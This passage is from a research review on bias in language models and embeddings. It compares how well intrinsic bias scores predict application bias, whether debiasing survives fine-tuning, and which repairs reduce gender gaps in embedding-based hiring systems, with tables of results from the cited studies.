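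In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) also found that the task's training data matter a great deal. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT to detect toxic comments, then trained them again with added copies of comments that swapped the group mentioned. The gap in true positive rates between comments about women and men fell from 0.036 to 0.005 for BERT, with similar falls for the other two. They built their test set by the same kind of swapping, which probably made the method look better than it would on ordinary comments.

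Biased task data can't fully explain the weak correlations, because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained every version of a given application on the same data. The best-supported explanation for the weak correlations in their study is the mismatch between word lists, at least for coreference. Task data may explain why a gap remained even when WEAT was zero.

Tests of bias and tests of fairness sometimes also concern different people. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) distinguishes bias in how a model represents a group from how well the model works for the group's members. Suppose people in the south use "northern" as an insult, and a sentiment classifier learns that the word is negative. Making the word neutral would make the classifier less accurate on text by southerners and no more accurate on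 text by northerners, who don't use the word.

Cabello and colleagues tested 13 language models and found no sign that those with weaker gender associations performed more equally for women and men. But the gaps in accuracy were at most 1.6 percentage points, so there was little difference to predict. The distinction between who writes a text and whom it describes matters less for CVs, because applicants write about themselves.

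Poor test data can change the apparent size of an application's bias. When Elsafoury and colleagues replaced their original test set with one that treated each group alike, BERT's gender gap in true positive rates fell from 0.111 to 0.036, though the model was the same.

They also report that intrinsic and extrinsic bias correlated consistently only on the balanced test set. The correlation was positive for CrowS-Pairs, which checks whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, mixed for StereoSet, and negative for SEAT, which would mean that the models with worse SEAT scores were fairer in use. This is weak evidence because such patterns can easily arise by chance with only three models.

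Both kinds of measure are also noisy. One version of the job-matching model in *Unified Work Embeddings* had a significant SEAT score of 1.508 with real job titles, but a non-significant 0.342 on a standard word set. On the application side, Cao and colleagues found that 4.6% of GPT-2's sentences were negative at one randomness setting and 15.6% at another. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten tests of model outputs on ten leading models. The tests ranked the models differently from most to least biased, so an embedding score can't match all of them.

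Statistical mistakes can hide this noise. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) audited six multilingual embedding models of the kind used to match people with jobs. It measured the average cosine between men's and women's biographies in the same profession, with a higher value taken to mean less bias. An early version of the analysis treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as independent, although each biography appeared in thousands of pairs, and found a difference of 0.0046 between two models to be overwhelmingly significant.

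Yadav replaced this with a comparison across 28 professions. Distilled models, which are trained to imitate another model, still scored much worse than the original E5 model, at about 0.59 compared with 0.78. But the difference was unstable, and sometimes reversed, after Yadav centred the vectors or removed their leading principal components. The measure also doesn't compare the cosines between people of different genders with those between people of the same gender, so a model that spreads all biographies further apart will look more biased even if gender has nothing to do with it.

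### Evidence on current embedding models

The recent hiring studies don't settle whether intrinsic scores predict bias in hiring. Yadav measured the embeddings but not the rankings a recruitment system would produce from them. Kitahara and Yamaguchi ran WEAT on two current embedding models but tested hiring behaviour in separate chat models. Both kinds of model showed stereotypes about the same job advertisements, which the researchers describe as indirect evidence.

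There is better evidence for chatbots that look up documents. As the previous section explained, Kim and colleagues found that a system's bias rose in a straight line with that of its retrieval model. They describe the relationship as

R = s × E + L + ε

R is the bias of the system's answers, E is the bias of the retrieval model, L is the bias of the language model when given no documents, and ε is the remainder. The sensitivity s measures how strongly the documents influence the answers. The same pattern appeared with a second retrieval model, E5-base-v2.

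Unlike a WEAT-style score, E comes from the results of test searches, so it already measures what the retrieval model does in use. This probably helps explain why it predicts the system's bias much better than scores based on the positions of words.

Even so, an engineer can't predict the final bias from the two models' separate biases. The original retrieval model favoured men. Adding it moved Llama 8B's bias further towards men, from −0.52 to −0.62, but moved Llama 70B's the other way, from −0.61 to −0.56. The engineer has to estimate s and ε by testing the combined system.

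In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to systems that read several documents at once. They did not change the retrieval model, but controlled which group the document in each position was about. They tested gender and political bias in four language models, and in 17 of 24 settings a weighted sum of the biases at each position predicted the system's bias for new combinations of groups. The weights differed between language models, and some were negative, so a document about a woman in those positions made the answers favour men slightly more.

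## Does debiasing a model before release make the finished application fairer?

Debiasing a model before release sometimes makes the finished application fairer, but usually only a little. When engineers debias a model and then train it for a task, the application tends to keep most of its gender gap, and in some tests the gap grows. Researchers disagree about how much of the benefit remains, partly because they have tested very different kinds of debiasing. Several got better results by also changing the task's training data.

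### How fine-tuning can bring bias back

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on labelled examples of a task, such as biographies labelled with occupations. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce errors on those examples. Suppose 85% of the surgeons in the examples are men. When a biography could belong to a surgeon or to some other doctor, the model makes fewer errors if it favours "surgeon" for men. It therefore learns to use gender, even if debiasing had removed that association earlier.

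The labels can also be biased even when the texts are not. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, give the example of "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking". Neither sentence is a stereotype, but if an annotator marks the first as implying the second, a model trained on the pair learns that nurses are women.

An engineer can also freeze the model, which means leaving its weights unchanged, and train only a classifier on its embeddings. This preserves the debiasing, but the classifier can still use any gender information left in the embeddings.

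### Debiasing on one task and fine-tuning on another

The most optimistic of the early studies is *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2021). The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while debiasing it, discarded the output layer, and fine-tuned the rest on new data with no further debiasing. They used adversarial training for gender, and for hate speech they penalised the model for relying on group names such as "Muslim". They measured this reliance by how much the model's prediction changed when they removed the name.

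The table shows the bias of the final application. For occupations, bias is the gap in true positive rate, in percentage points. For coreference, it is the gap in F1 points on WinoBias. For hate speech, it is the total deviation in false positive rates across group names. The first stage used different biographies for the occupation test, biographies for the coreference test, and the other hate speech dataset for each hate speech test.

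| Final task | No first stage | First stage without debiasing | First stage with debiasing | Debiasing on the final task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Coreference | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | not tested |
| Hate speech (Gab) | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Hate speech (Stormfront) | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The gender results are weak. In the occupation test, extra training on biographies accounts for most of the improvement, and debiasing adds only 0.6 points, about the same as the variation between runs. For coreference, the first stage widened the gap and debiasing only partly reversed this. When Jin and colleagues tried to treat three kinds of bias in one model, one version narrowed the coreference gap to 4.9 points, but five of its six training runs produced unusable systems.

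Debiasing on the final task worked better than debiasing in the first stage in all three tests where the table allows a comparison. First-stage debiasing did better in a separate test of bias against African American English, where accuracy on harmless tweets in that dialect was 79% with no debiasing, 77% to 78% with debiasing on the final task, and 80% to 81% with debiasing in the first stage. Jin and colleagues accept that first-stage debiasing does not match debiasing on the final task overall. They recommend it mainly because it takes fewer resources and doesn't require the company that fine-tunes the model to collect data on people's gender.

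The effect of debiasing partly survived fine-tuning in the hate speech models because debiasing had reduced both their reliance on group names and the gradient of that reliance, which is how fast it changes when the weights change. Early fine-tuning steps therefore did little to restore the reliance.

### The case for blaming the task data

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. "Upstream" means before the model is adapted to a task, and "downstream" means during or after. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from Bias in Bios biographies with the pronouns removed, and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, they applied Sent-Debias at various strengths, added random noise to the word embeddings, or replaced the pre-trained weights with random ones.

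None of this made much difference to the occupation classifier. Sent-Debias reduced the model's tendency to prefer "she" in sentences such as "she is a nurse", but after fine-tuning, male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to be classified correctly. Even the model with random weights ended up with a similar pattern of gaps across occupations (a correlation of 0.93), so it must have learned that pattern from the biographies.

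A regression supported the same conclusion. Reducing the model's original bias by as much as Sent-Debias did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. A 10% rise in the share of an occupation's biographies that were about women was associated with a 6.5% change in that ratio.

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, object to how Steed and colleagues measured the original bias, which was to have the model choose between "he" and "she". The model makes that choice from its final vector, and Sent-Debias removes gender from that vector, so the test will show little bias even if the model still associates nurses with women. But Sent-Debias also scored best when Tokpo and colleagues reversed the test and had the model predict the stereotyped word. The objection doesn't affect the main finding either, since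 the gaps in the finished classifier hardly changed.

A more serious problem is that the regression shows only a correlation. When Steed and colleagues changed the data directly, by balancing the numbers of women and men in each occupation, the gaps stayed almost the same instead of shrinking as expected. Orgad and colleagues, by contrast, found that balancing the same dataset made RoBERTa's errors much less stereotyped. One possible reason is that Steed and colleagues had already removed the pronouns, so balancing had less left to correct.

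The toxicity results also show that pre-training can matter. RoBERTa classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Removing from the task data every comment that mentioned one of the identity terms left its pattern of errors almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.93 with the original). In a model without pre-training, the original pattern disappeared after the same change. When the task data contain no comments about a group, the model evidently relies on what it learned in pre-training.

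### Is downstream mitigation enough?

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work with BERT at the US bank Wells Fargo. Their experiments don't fully support the title, because the only changes they made to the model before fine-tuning were random noise and random weights, neither of which is a serious debiasing method.

The researchers developed a better way to clean the task data. Balancing women and men within occupations again had little effect. They then searched BERT's embeddings for words close to "he" or "she" that were common in the biographies, and deleted the top 75. After this, the gap narrowed in every occupation for the pre-trained model, though they show this in charts and don't give an average.

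They also scored each word by projecting its word2vec vector onto the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues, then averaged the scores over each biography. The sign of the average identified the person's gender 96% of the time, although the method used no gender labels. Deleting the words with high scores narrowed the gaps about as much as the search of BERT's embeddings had. An engineer can therefore use a gender direction to find proxies for gender in the data, even if removing the direction from the vectors does little good.

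### Comparing 28 models

Kaneko and colleagues tested general-purpose debiasing more broadly, using seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They debiased each version in three ways, giving 28 models including the originals. One method removed gender from the vectors in every layer, another trained on gender-swapped text, and the third increased dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. All three methods reduced intrinsic bias, but the results after fine-tuning depended on the task.

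| Task | Training examples | Male words per female word in the data | Effect of debiasing on the application's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging how similar two sentences are | 5,700 | 1.6 | Decrease |
| Predicting occupations | 251,000 | 1.7 | Increase |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 392,700 | 2.5 | Increase |

Kaneko and colleagues measured bias in two of the original models and their debiased versions over 5,500 steps of fine-tuning. Bias rose in all of them. Even early in training, a debiased model was sometimes more biased than its original.

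They suggest that debiasing survived the sentence similarity task because that task had so little training data. They also point out that bias increased in more models on the tasks with more male-dominated text. Both explanations are plausible, but the three datasets rank in the same order by size and by imbalance, so the results can't distinguish between them.

Intrinsic bias scores also predicted poorly which models would be fairer. Across the 28 models, rank correlations between three intrinsic scores and bias in the three tasks ranged from −0.20 to 0.53. When Kaneko and colleagues measured intrinsic bias again after fine-tuning, only one of the nine correlations was significant.

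They rightly criticise Jin and colleagues for testing gender with only one model and two datasets. But they also say Jin and colleagues argued that fine-tuning leaves debiased models unaffected, when that paper claimed only that part of the debiasing effect carries over.

Tokpo and colleagues reached a similar view of general-purpose debiasing after testing three methods on BERT-large and ALBERT-large: Sent-Debias, training on gender-swapped text, and Context-Debias, which retrains the model to make the vectors for stereotyped words perpendicular to those for gendered words. None of the three significantly narrowed the gap in true positive rates by itself. The gap did narrow significantly when they scrubbed the task data or added gender-swapped copies to it, and they got the best result by using gender-swapped text both before and during fine-tuning.

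Sent-Debias did help on another measure, how much a prediction changes when someone swaps the gendered words in a text. It probably helped because it corrects each sentence vector just before classification, so it still operates in the finished application and isn't really an upstream method when used this way.

### FACU

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, report more encouraging results. Their method, which the 2026 revision of the paper calls FACU (fairness-aware concept unlearning), retrains a language model on questions such as "Who are wealthy?" Each question x has a stereotyped answer s ("men") and a counter-stereotyped answer a ("women"). Training minimises the average over the questions of

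L = λ₁ log P(s|x) − λ₂ log P(a|x) + λ₃ (P(s|x) − P(a|x))² + λ₄ KL

The first term makes the stereotyped answer less likely, and the second makes the other answer more likely. The third, the gap term, penalises any difference in likelihood between the two answers. KL protects the model's other abilities by measuring how far its answers to a separate set of general questions have moved from the original model's.

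Suppose the model gives "men" a probability of 0.78 and "women" 0.22. The gap term is the square of the difference, 0.56² ≈ 0.31. It falls to zero when the two probabilities are equal, and rises to 0.64 if training overshoots to 0.1 for "men" and 0.9 for "women". Without the gap term, the first two terms would keep pushing the probabilities in the same direction after they became equal.

Arzaghi and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion). The table shows the difference between the average probabilities of the two answers.

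| Model | Original | Without the gap term | FACU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.560 | 0.390 | 0.059 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.092 |
| Phi-3 | 0.418 | 0.984 | 0.029 |

Without the gap term, Gemma and Phi almost always chose the counter-stereotyped answer, which reversed the bias. FACU brought all three models close to balance, though errors in opposite directions on individual questions can cancel out in a difference between averages. The effect was smaller on questions unlike those used in training. On CrowS-Pairs, for example, the gap fell from 0.616 to 0.427 for Llama but only from 0.631 to 0.600 for Phi.

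### FACU in decisions about jobs, income and credit

Arzaghi and colleagues then used the models to predict whether people had a job (22,835 people in Utah), whether they earned over $50,000 (48,842 people) and whether they were a good credit risk (1,000 people). They turned each person's record into text, such as "sex is Male. age is 31." In one set-up they froze the model and trained a logistic regression on its embeddings. In the other they fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

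The table shows the demographic parity gap before and after FACU. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of women and men who get a positive prediction.

| Model and set-up | Employment | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, frozen | 8.4 → 7.1 | 30.2 → 29.9 | 7.9 → 7.3 |
| Gemma, frozen | 7.1 → 5.4 | 30.3 → 30.1 | 6.3 → 6.7 |
| Phi, frozen | 7.5 → 6.3 | 30.3 → 30.2 | 3.8 → 2.4 |
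| Llama, fine-tuned | 5.1 → 4.5 | 30.8 → 30.3 | 5.0 → 11.8 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 4.7 → 3.9 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 10.7 → 7.8 |
| Phi, fine-tuned | 7.5 → 7.3 | 34.2 → 33.1 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

The gap narrowed in 16 of 18 cases. The same 16 improved on equalised odds, which adds up the differences between women and men in true and false positive rates. Both improvements were statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the test counts only how often a gap narrowed, not by how much. On income, where the gap was largest, FACU narrowed it by at most about one point out of 30. The difference in accuracy between women and men didn't improve significantly (p = 0.089).

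The credit results for the fine-tuned models are of little use because these models were only 64% to 68% accurate, with or without FACU. Approving everyone would be about 70% accurate, since about 70% of the people in that dataset are good credit risks.

Arzaghi and colleagues also combined FACU with counterfactual data augmentation of the task data. On employment, the demographic parity gaps were:

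| Model and set-up | Neither | FACU | Augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, frozen | 8.4 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma, frozen | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Phi, frozen | 7.5 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Phi, fine-tuned | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Combining the two methods removed about 80% of the gap in frozen models, far more than their separate effects would suggest. In fine-tuned models, the combination did no better than FACU alone. The large effect also didn't extend to the other datasets. On the income dataset, the frozen models' gaps stayed between 28.8 and 30.1 points. On the credit dataset, the combination narrowed Llama's gap but widened Gemma's and Phi's, and it lowered accuracy by about nine or ten points for all three.

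The abstract of the 2025 version reports that debiasing the model improved demographic parity by up to 82%. In the revised results, the largest improvement from FACU alone is 49%, for one of the unreliable credit models.

Combining FACU with self-debiasing, which prompts the model to reconsider its answers, gave inconsistent results. On employment, it cut the fine-tuned Llama's gap from 5.1 to 0.7 points but raised Phi's from 7.5 to 15.7.

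All three are generative language models, not dedicated embedding models. The frozen set-up is closer to how companies use embeddings, but the inputs were short lists of facts that stated each person's sex. The results may not apply to CVs or search.

### Why the studies disagree

Debiasing seems to carry over better when it targets associations that the later task uses, which probably explains much of the difference in results. Jin and colleagues had their clearest success when they debiased a model on one hate speech dataset and fine-tuned it on another, and they did worst when they moved from biographies to coreference. FACU's training questions were about money and work, as were the decisions it was tested on. The methods Kaneko and colleagues tested weren't aimed at any particular task.

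Freezing the model after debiasing does not consistently make the application fairer than fine-tuning it. When Jin and colleagues compared the two, freezing reduced the deviation in false positive rates from 12.2 to 7.8 on the Gab data but increased it from 6.9 to 8.2 on Stormfront. In the African American English test, freezing reduced accuracy on harmless tweets from 81% to 65%. They suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the task properly, so the classifier relies on crude cues. FACU by itself had a larger effect on employment with frozen models, but a larger effect on income with fine-tuned ones.

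The fine-tuning method may matter too. Kaneko and colleagues updated all the model's weights on the task data, and the bias returned. LoRA leaves the debiased weights unchanged, which may help explain why some of FACU's effect survived.

The task data matter in all of these studies, but it isn't clear whether their quantity or bias matters more. Steed and colleagues' toxicity results suggest that upstream debiasing should be most useful when the task data are scarce or say little about the group in question. Testing this would require varying the amount of task data while keeping their bias constant, which none of these studies did.

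## Which repairs work in hiring systems built on embeddings?

The best-supported repair is deleting names, pronouns and other gender markers from CVs before embedding them, but the evidence is thin and comes mainly from synthetic CVs. In a test on real CVs, replacing gendered words did not help, while adversarial training nearly closed the gap between women and men.

### How hiring tools use embeddings

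The simplest hiring tool works like an embedding-based search engine, with the job advertisement as the query and the CVs as the documents, and needs no data on past hiring. A more elaborate tool trains a model to predict the scores that recruiters gave earlier applicants, using the embeddings and facts such as years of experience. That model can pick up bias from the past scores as well as from the embeddings.

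Some matching systems use a cross-encoder instead of comparing embeddings. It reads an advertisement and a CV together and produces a single score for the pair.

### Wilson and Caliskan's test

Researchers often test ranking tools by putting different names on identical CVs. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces this design to experiments in which researchers sent matched fictitious applications to employers. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used it to test three open embedding models built on the language model Mistral-7B.

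The study used 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. The CVs carried first names typical of Black women, Black men, White women or White men, always with the surname Williams. For each job description, the study selected the 10% of CVs with the highest cosine similarity to it and checked whether the groups appeared equally often. It tested three models on each of the nine occupations, for a total of 27 tests.

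Male names appeared significantly more often in 51.9% of the tests and female names in 11.1%. The imbalance was greater for race, with White names ahead in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. These percentages count tests, so they don't measure how much more often one group's names appeared.

The gender result is less clear than it looks, because comparisons within each racial group are hard to reconcile with a general preference for male names. When Wilson and Caliskan compared only White names, women were ahead in 25.9% of tests and men in 18.5%. Among Black names, women were ahead in 66.7% and men in 14.8%.

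The racial result depended on how common the names were. In the main tests, the White names were about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black names in a large collection of text, to match the US population. With equally frequent names, Black names were ahead in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore be responding partly to how common a name is, which would still harm applicants with rare names.

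### Bias or general instability?

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran similar tests on four commercial embedding models and found no consistently favoured group. With Cohere's model, White women were the most common group among the top 10% of CVs in 48% of cases. With Mistral's, they were the most common group in only 5% of cases, and White men were in 73%.

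They also measured how often a CV drops out of the top results when only its name changes. When the new name suggested a different gender or race, nearly half of the CVs in the top five dropped out. But swapping a name for another from the same group had much the same effect, and with Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed out 73% of the top five. Much of this movement comes from a general sensitivity to small changes, so removing a gender direction wouldn't stop it.

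Mistral's model also treated the genders differently. Changing a male name to a female one pushed 63% of CVs out of the top five, compared with 28% for the reverse change.

The direction of bias also varies among chat models that screen CVs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 13 models and found that only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points.

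Deleting names would prevent the effects of name swaps, whether those effects come from bias or instability. But Wilson and Caliskan warn that schools, places and word choice can also reveal a person's group. They cite earlier research that found words such as "cared" more often in women's CVs and words such as "repaired" more often in men's.

### Scrubbing compared with adversarial training

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys compared scrubbing with adversarial training, which uses gradient reversal to hide gender from the scoring model. Their CVs came from FairCVdb, a synthetic dataset of 24,000 profiles. As Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, each profile combines a biography from Bias in Bios with generated facts such as education, experience and languages. A formula weighted by recruitment experts turns these facts into an unbiased score. A second set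 of scores has a deliberate gender bias.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained their models on the biased scores because an employer would normally have only past decisions to learn from. To reproduce the bias, a model has to infer which biographies describe women. This is easy with the original biographies and harder, but still possible, with scrubbed ones.

The main fairness measure starts with the 100 best candidates according to the unbiased scores. Recall is the share of these candidates that the trained model also puts in its top 100, and the recall gap is men's recall minus women's. The published figures imply that the true top 100 contained 49 men and 51 women. With RoBERTa embeddings and no repair, the model found 44 of the men (0.898) and 18 of the women (0.353), a gap of 0.545.

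| Repair, with RoBERTa | Qualified men found | Qualified women found | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 of 49 | 18 of 51 | 0.545 |
| Adversarial training | 44 of 49 | 35 of 51 | 0.212 |
| Scrubbing | 39 of 49 | 34 of 51 | 0.129 |
| Both | 43 of 49 | 32 of 51 | 0.250 |

Scrubbing left the smallest gap between women and men, but adversarial training found one more qualified woman and five more qualified men. The gap after scrubbing is smaller only because the model missed more of the men. An employer who looked only at the gap would choose the repair that found fewer qualified candidates.

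One person changes recall by about 0.02, so the three repaired versions differ by only a few people. When choosing training settings for the unrepaired version, the researchers already penalised differences between the scores it gave women and men, so a system built without that step could be worse.

### Results for all nine embedding models

RoBERTa turns out to be unusual. The table gives the recall gap for every model.

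| Embedding model | No repair | Adversarial training | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.568 | 0.331 | 0.190 | 0.170 |
| GloVe | 0.627 | 0.190 | 0.208 | 0.172 |
| BERT | 0.526 | 0.449 | 0.150 | 0.232 |
| RoBERTa | 0.545 | 0.212 | 0.129 | 0.250 |
| MPNet | 0.545 | 0.251 | 0.150 | 0.132 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.486 | 0.271 | 0.129 | 0.232 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.526 | 0.308 | 0.209 | 0.131 |
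| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.488 | 0.391 | 0.151 | 0.111 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.527 | 0.351 | 0.089 | 0.252 |

(For BERT with adversarial training, the paper prints a gap of 0.486, but its own recall figures give 0.449.)

Scrubbing gave a smaller gap than adversarial training for eight of the nine models and found more qualified women for seven. Adding adversarial training to scrubbing narrowed the gap for five models and widened it for four, but the combination found more qualified women than scrubbing alone for seven. With BERT and all-mpnet-base-v2, the gap widened only because the number of qualified men found rose more than the number of qualified women. Comparing the gaps alone therefore understates how well the combination works.

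The best repair differed between OpenAI's two models. Scrubbing alone gave the small model the narrowest gap in the table, and adding adversarial training nearly tripled that gap. The large model did best with both methods. After scrubbing, gender was easiest to detect in the large model's embeddings, yet its gap was about average, so leakage was a poor predictor of which model would disadvantage women most.

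### What the synthetic data leave out

The bias in FairCVdb is simpler than bias in real hiring. The generated facts were scored fairly to begin with, and the bias depends directly on gender, so a repair that hides gender can remove most of it. Real recruiters may also mark people down for career breaks or part-time work, and a model could learn those penalties even from CVs that don't reveal the applicant's gender.

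CVs also contain fewer gendered pronouns for scrubbing to remove. Web biographies are usually in the third person, with a "she" or "he" in almost every sentence, but people rarely refer to themselves that way in a CV.

Peña and colleagues propose a form of scrubbing that doesn't depend on a fixed list. They train a scoring model and use Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each word affects the model's scores. They then delete influential words that seem irrelevant to the job or are linked to gender, retrain the model, and repeat. This could catch words that a list of pronouns and titles misses, though someone still has to decide which words are irrelevant.

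### Tests on real CVs

*Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (Rus, Luppes and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite result for about 900,000 real CVs from DPG Recruitment in the Netherlands. The company had removed names and contact details, but a classifier could still predict gender from averaged word2vec vectors with an AUC of 0.94. The researchers then matched each of 10,000 CVs from this set to the nearest job vacancy and compared the salaries.

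| Repair | AUC for predicting gender | Annual pay gap in recommended jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond anonymisation | 0.94 | €1,680 |
| Replacing gendered words | 0.93 | €1,900 |
| Adversarial training | 0.82 | €180 |

Replacing words such as "she" and "woman" probably failed because the anonymised CVs contained few of them.

Adversarial training brought the average gap close to zero, but the gap in median hourly pay rose slightly, from €0.22 to €0.33. The recommendations may also have become less useful. In a separate test of predicting which industries interested a person, the share of correct industries found fell from 37% to 21%. The gaps were measured in jobs recommended to people, not in candidates recommended to employers.

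Some evidence from real CVs suggests that removing gender information also helps rankings. *ConFit v2* (2025) describes a system for matching CVs with jobs, trained on CVs without gender information. Restoring that information widened the gender gap in the rankings by about 6% to 10%, depending on the training method. Only about 15% of the CVs had any gender information to restore, so the effect could be larger where every applicant states their gender.

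### Choosing a different embedding model

A company that can't repair an embedding model may be able to replace it. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) compared 11 openly available models as possible replacements. The researchers work at Malt, a marketplace for freelancers, and used language models to write 4,019 profiles in five languages. They also made "twins" of 669 profiles, changing only the grammatical gender, for example from "développeur" to "développeuse" in French.

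In English and Dutch, the twins ranked almost identically with every model. The English twins differed by only a few pronouns, so this result doesn't contradict the studies that swapped names. In French, Spanish and German, where job titles and adjectives often show gender, many twins ranked far apart.

The table shows results for four of the models on searches with a full project description. Ranking quality is NDCG@10, on a scale of 0 to 1. The other columns show how often both twins reached the top ten, as a share of the cases in which at least one did.

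| Model | Ranking quality | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Embed v2 (large) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| E5 (base) | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

With E5, almost all the changes favoured the masculine version. Arctic Embed v2 ranked candidates best and didn't consistently favour either gender, so a company switching from E5 would improve on both measures. But in nearly half of the Spanish cases, only one of a candidate's two versions made the top ten. Changes that cancel out on average still keep individual women and men off the shortlist.

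The dataset covers mostly technology jobs, and the twins don't differ in name or career history. Jouanneau and colleagues warn that a good result doesn't show that a model is fair.

How a company fine-tunes its model may also matter. Distillation made E5 look more biased in Yadav's audit, though that result was unstable. Training E5 to classify pairs of texts as relevant or irrelevant made no significant difference on the same measure. The distilled models also placed stereotyped sentences about professions slightly closer to their context than sentences that contradicted the stereotypes. These results are a reason to test a distilled model carefully, but not to reject it.

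### Results for real applicants

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Their study shows what human review can add, although Jobindex's recommendation system is a cross-encoder, not an embedding model. They divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means equal chances.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
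|---|---|
| The system's top recommendations | 0.699 |
| Recruiters searching by themselves | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who first looked at the recommendations | 0.854 |

Recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, so the kinds of jobs they used them for may explain part of the difference between the last two rows. The comparison also covers everyone with a CV online, whatever their profession, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if nobody discriminated.

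Jobindex had hidden names, photos and gender from recruiters since 2021. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the system may have learned its bias from earlier decisions, made when recruiters could still see these details. If so, hiding gender from recruiters isn't enough when the training data come from before the change.

Averages can also hide problems in particular jobs. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened using online games, not CVs. The vendor tried to debias every model. Across all applications, it recommended Black applicants at 90% of the rate for White applicants, above the 80% threshold in US guidelines. But among individual positions with enough data, 10.6% fell below the threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin.

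Gender gaps at Jobindex also varied by occupation. Among people with CVs in the relevant field, women were 0.59 times as likely as men to be contacted about electricians' jobs and 1.39 times as likely to be contacted about senior executive posts. An employer therefore needs to test a repaired system separately for each kind of job it fills.

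## What does debiasing cost, and which biases does it miss?

Light debiasing usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but removing all gender information must reduce it whenever the correct answers differ between women and men. Most methods assume two genders and English grammar, so they miss many biases. Some researchers think engineers should leave embeddings unchanged and correct the decisions made with them.

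### Why complete erasure limits accuracy

Suppose a classifier has to tell nurses from engineers, and the 200 people it classifies divide like this:

| | Nurses | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 | 20 |
| Men | 30 | 70 |

If the embeddings contain no information about gender, women's and men's vectors have the same distribution, so any classifier will label the same share of each group as nurses. Suppose 80 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men are nurses, and the rest are engineers. A classifier that labels 50 people in each group as nurses misses at least 30 of the female nurses and mislabels at least 20 of the male engineers, so the two groups' error rates add up to at least 50%. Labeling 60 in each group changes the minimum errors to 20 and 30, with the same total. The total can't fall below 50% because the groups' shares of nurses differ by 50 percentage points.

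Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general rule:

Err_women + Err_men ≥ |p_women − p_men|

Err is a group's error rate, and p is the share of the group for whom the correct answer is "yes" (here, "nurse"). At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the difference in p or more, which is 25% in the example. More data or a better classifier can't change this. If the erasure is only partial, the minimum sum of the two error rates falls by the total variation distance between the groups' vectors, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. LEACE equalises only the averages, so it may leave some of that distance.

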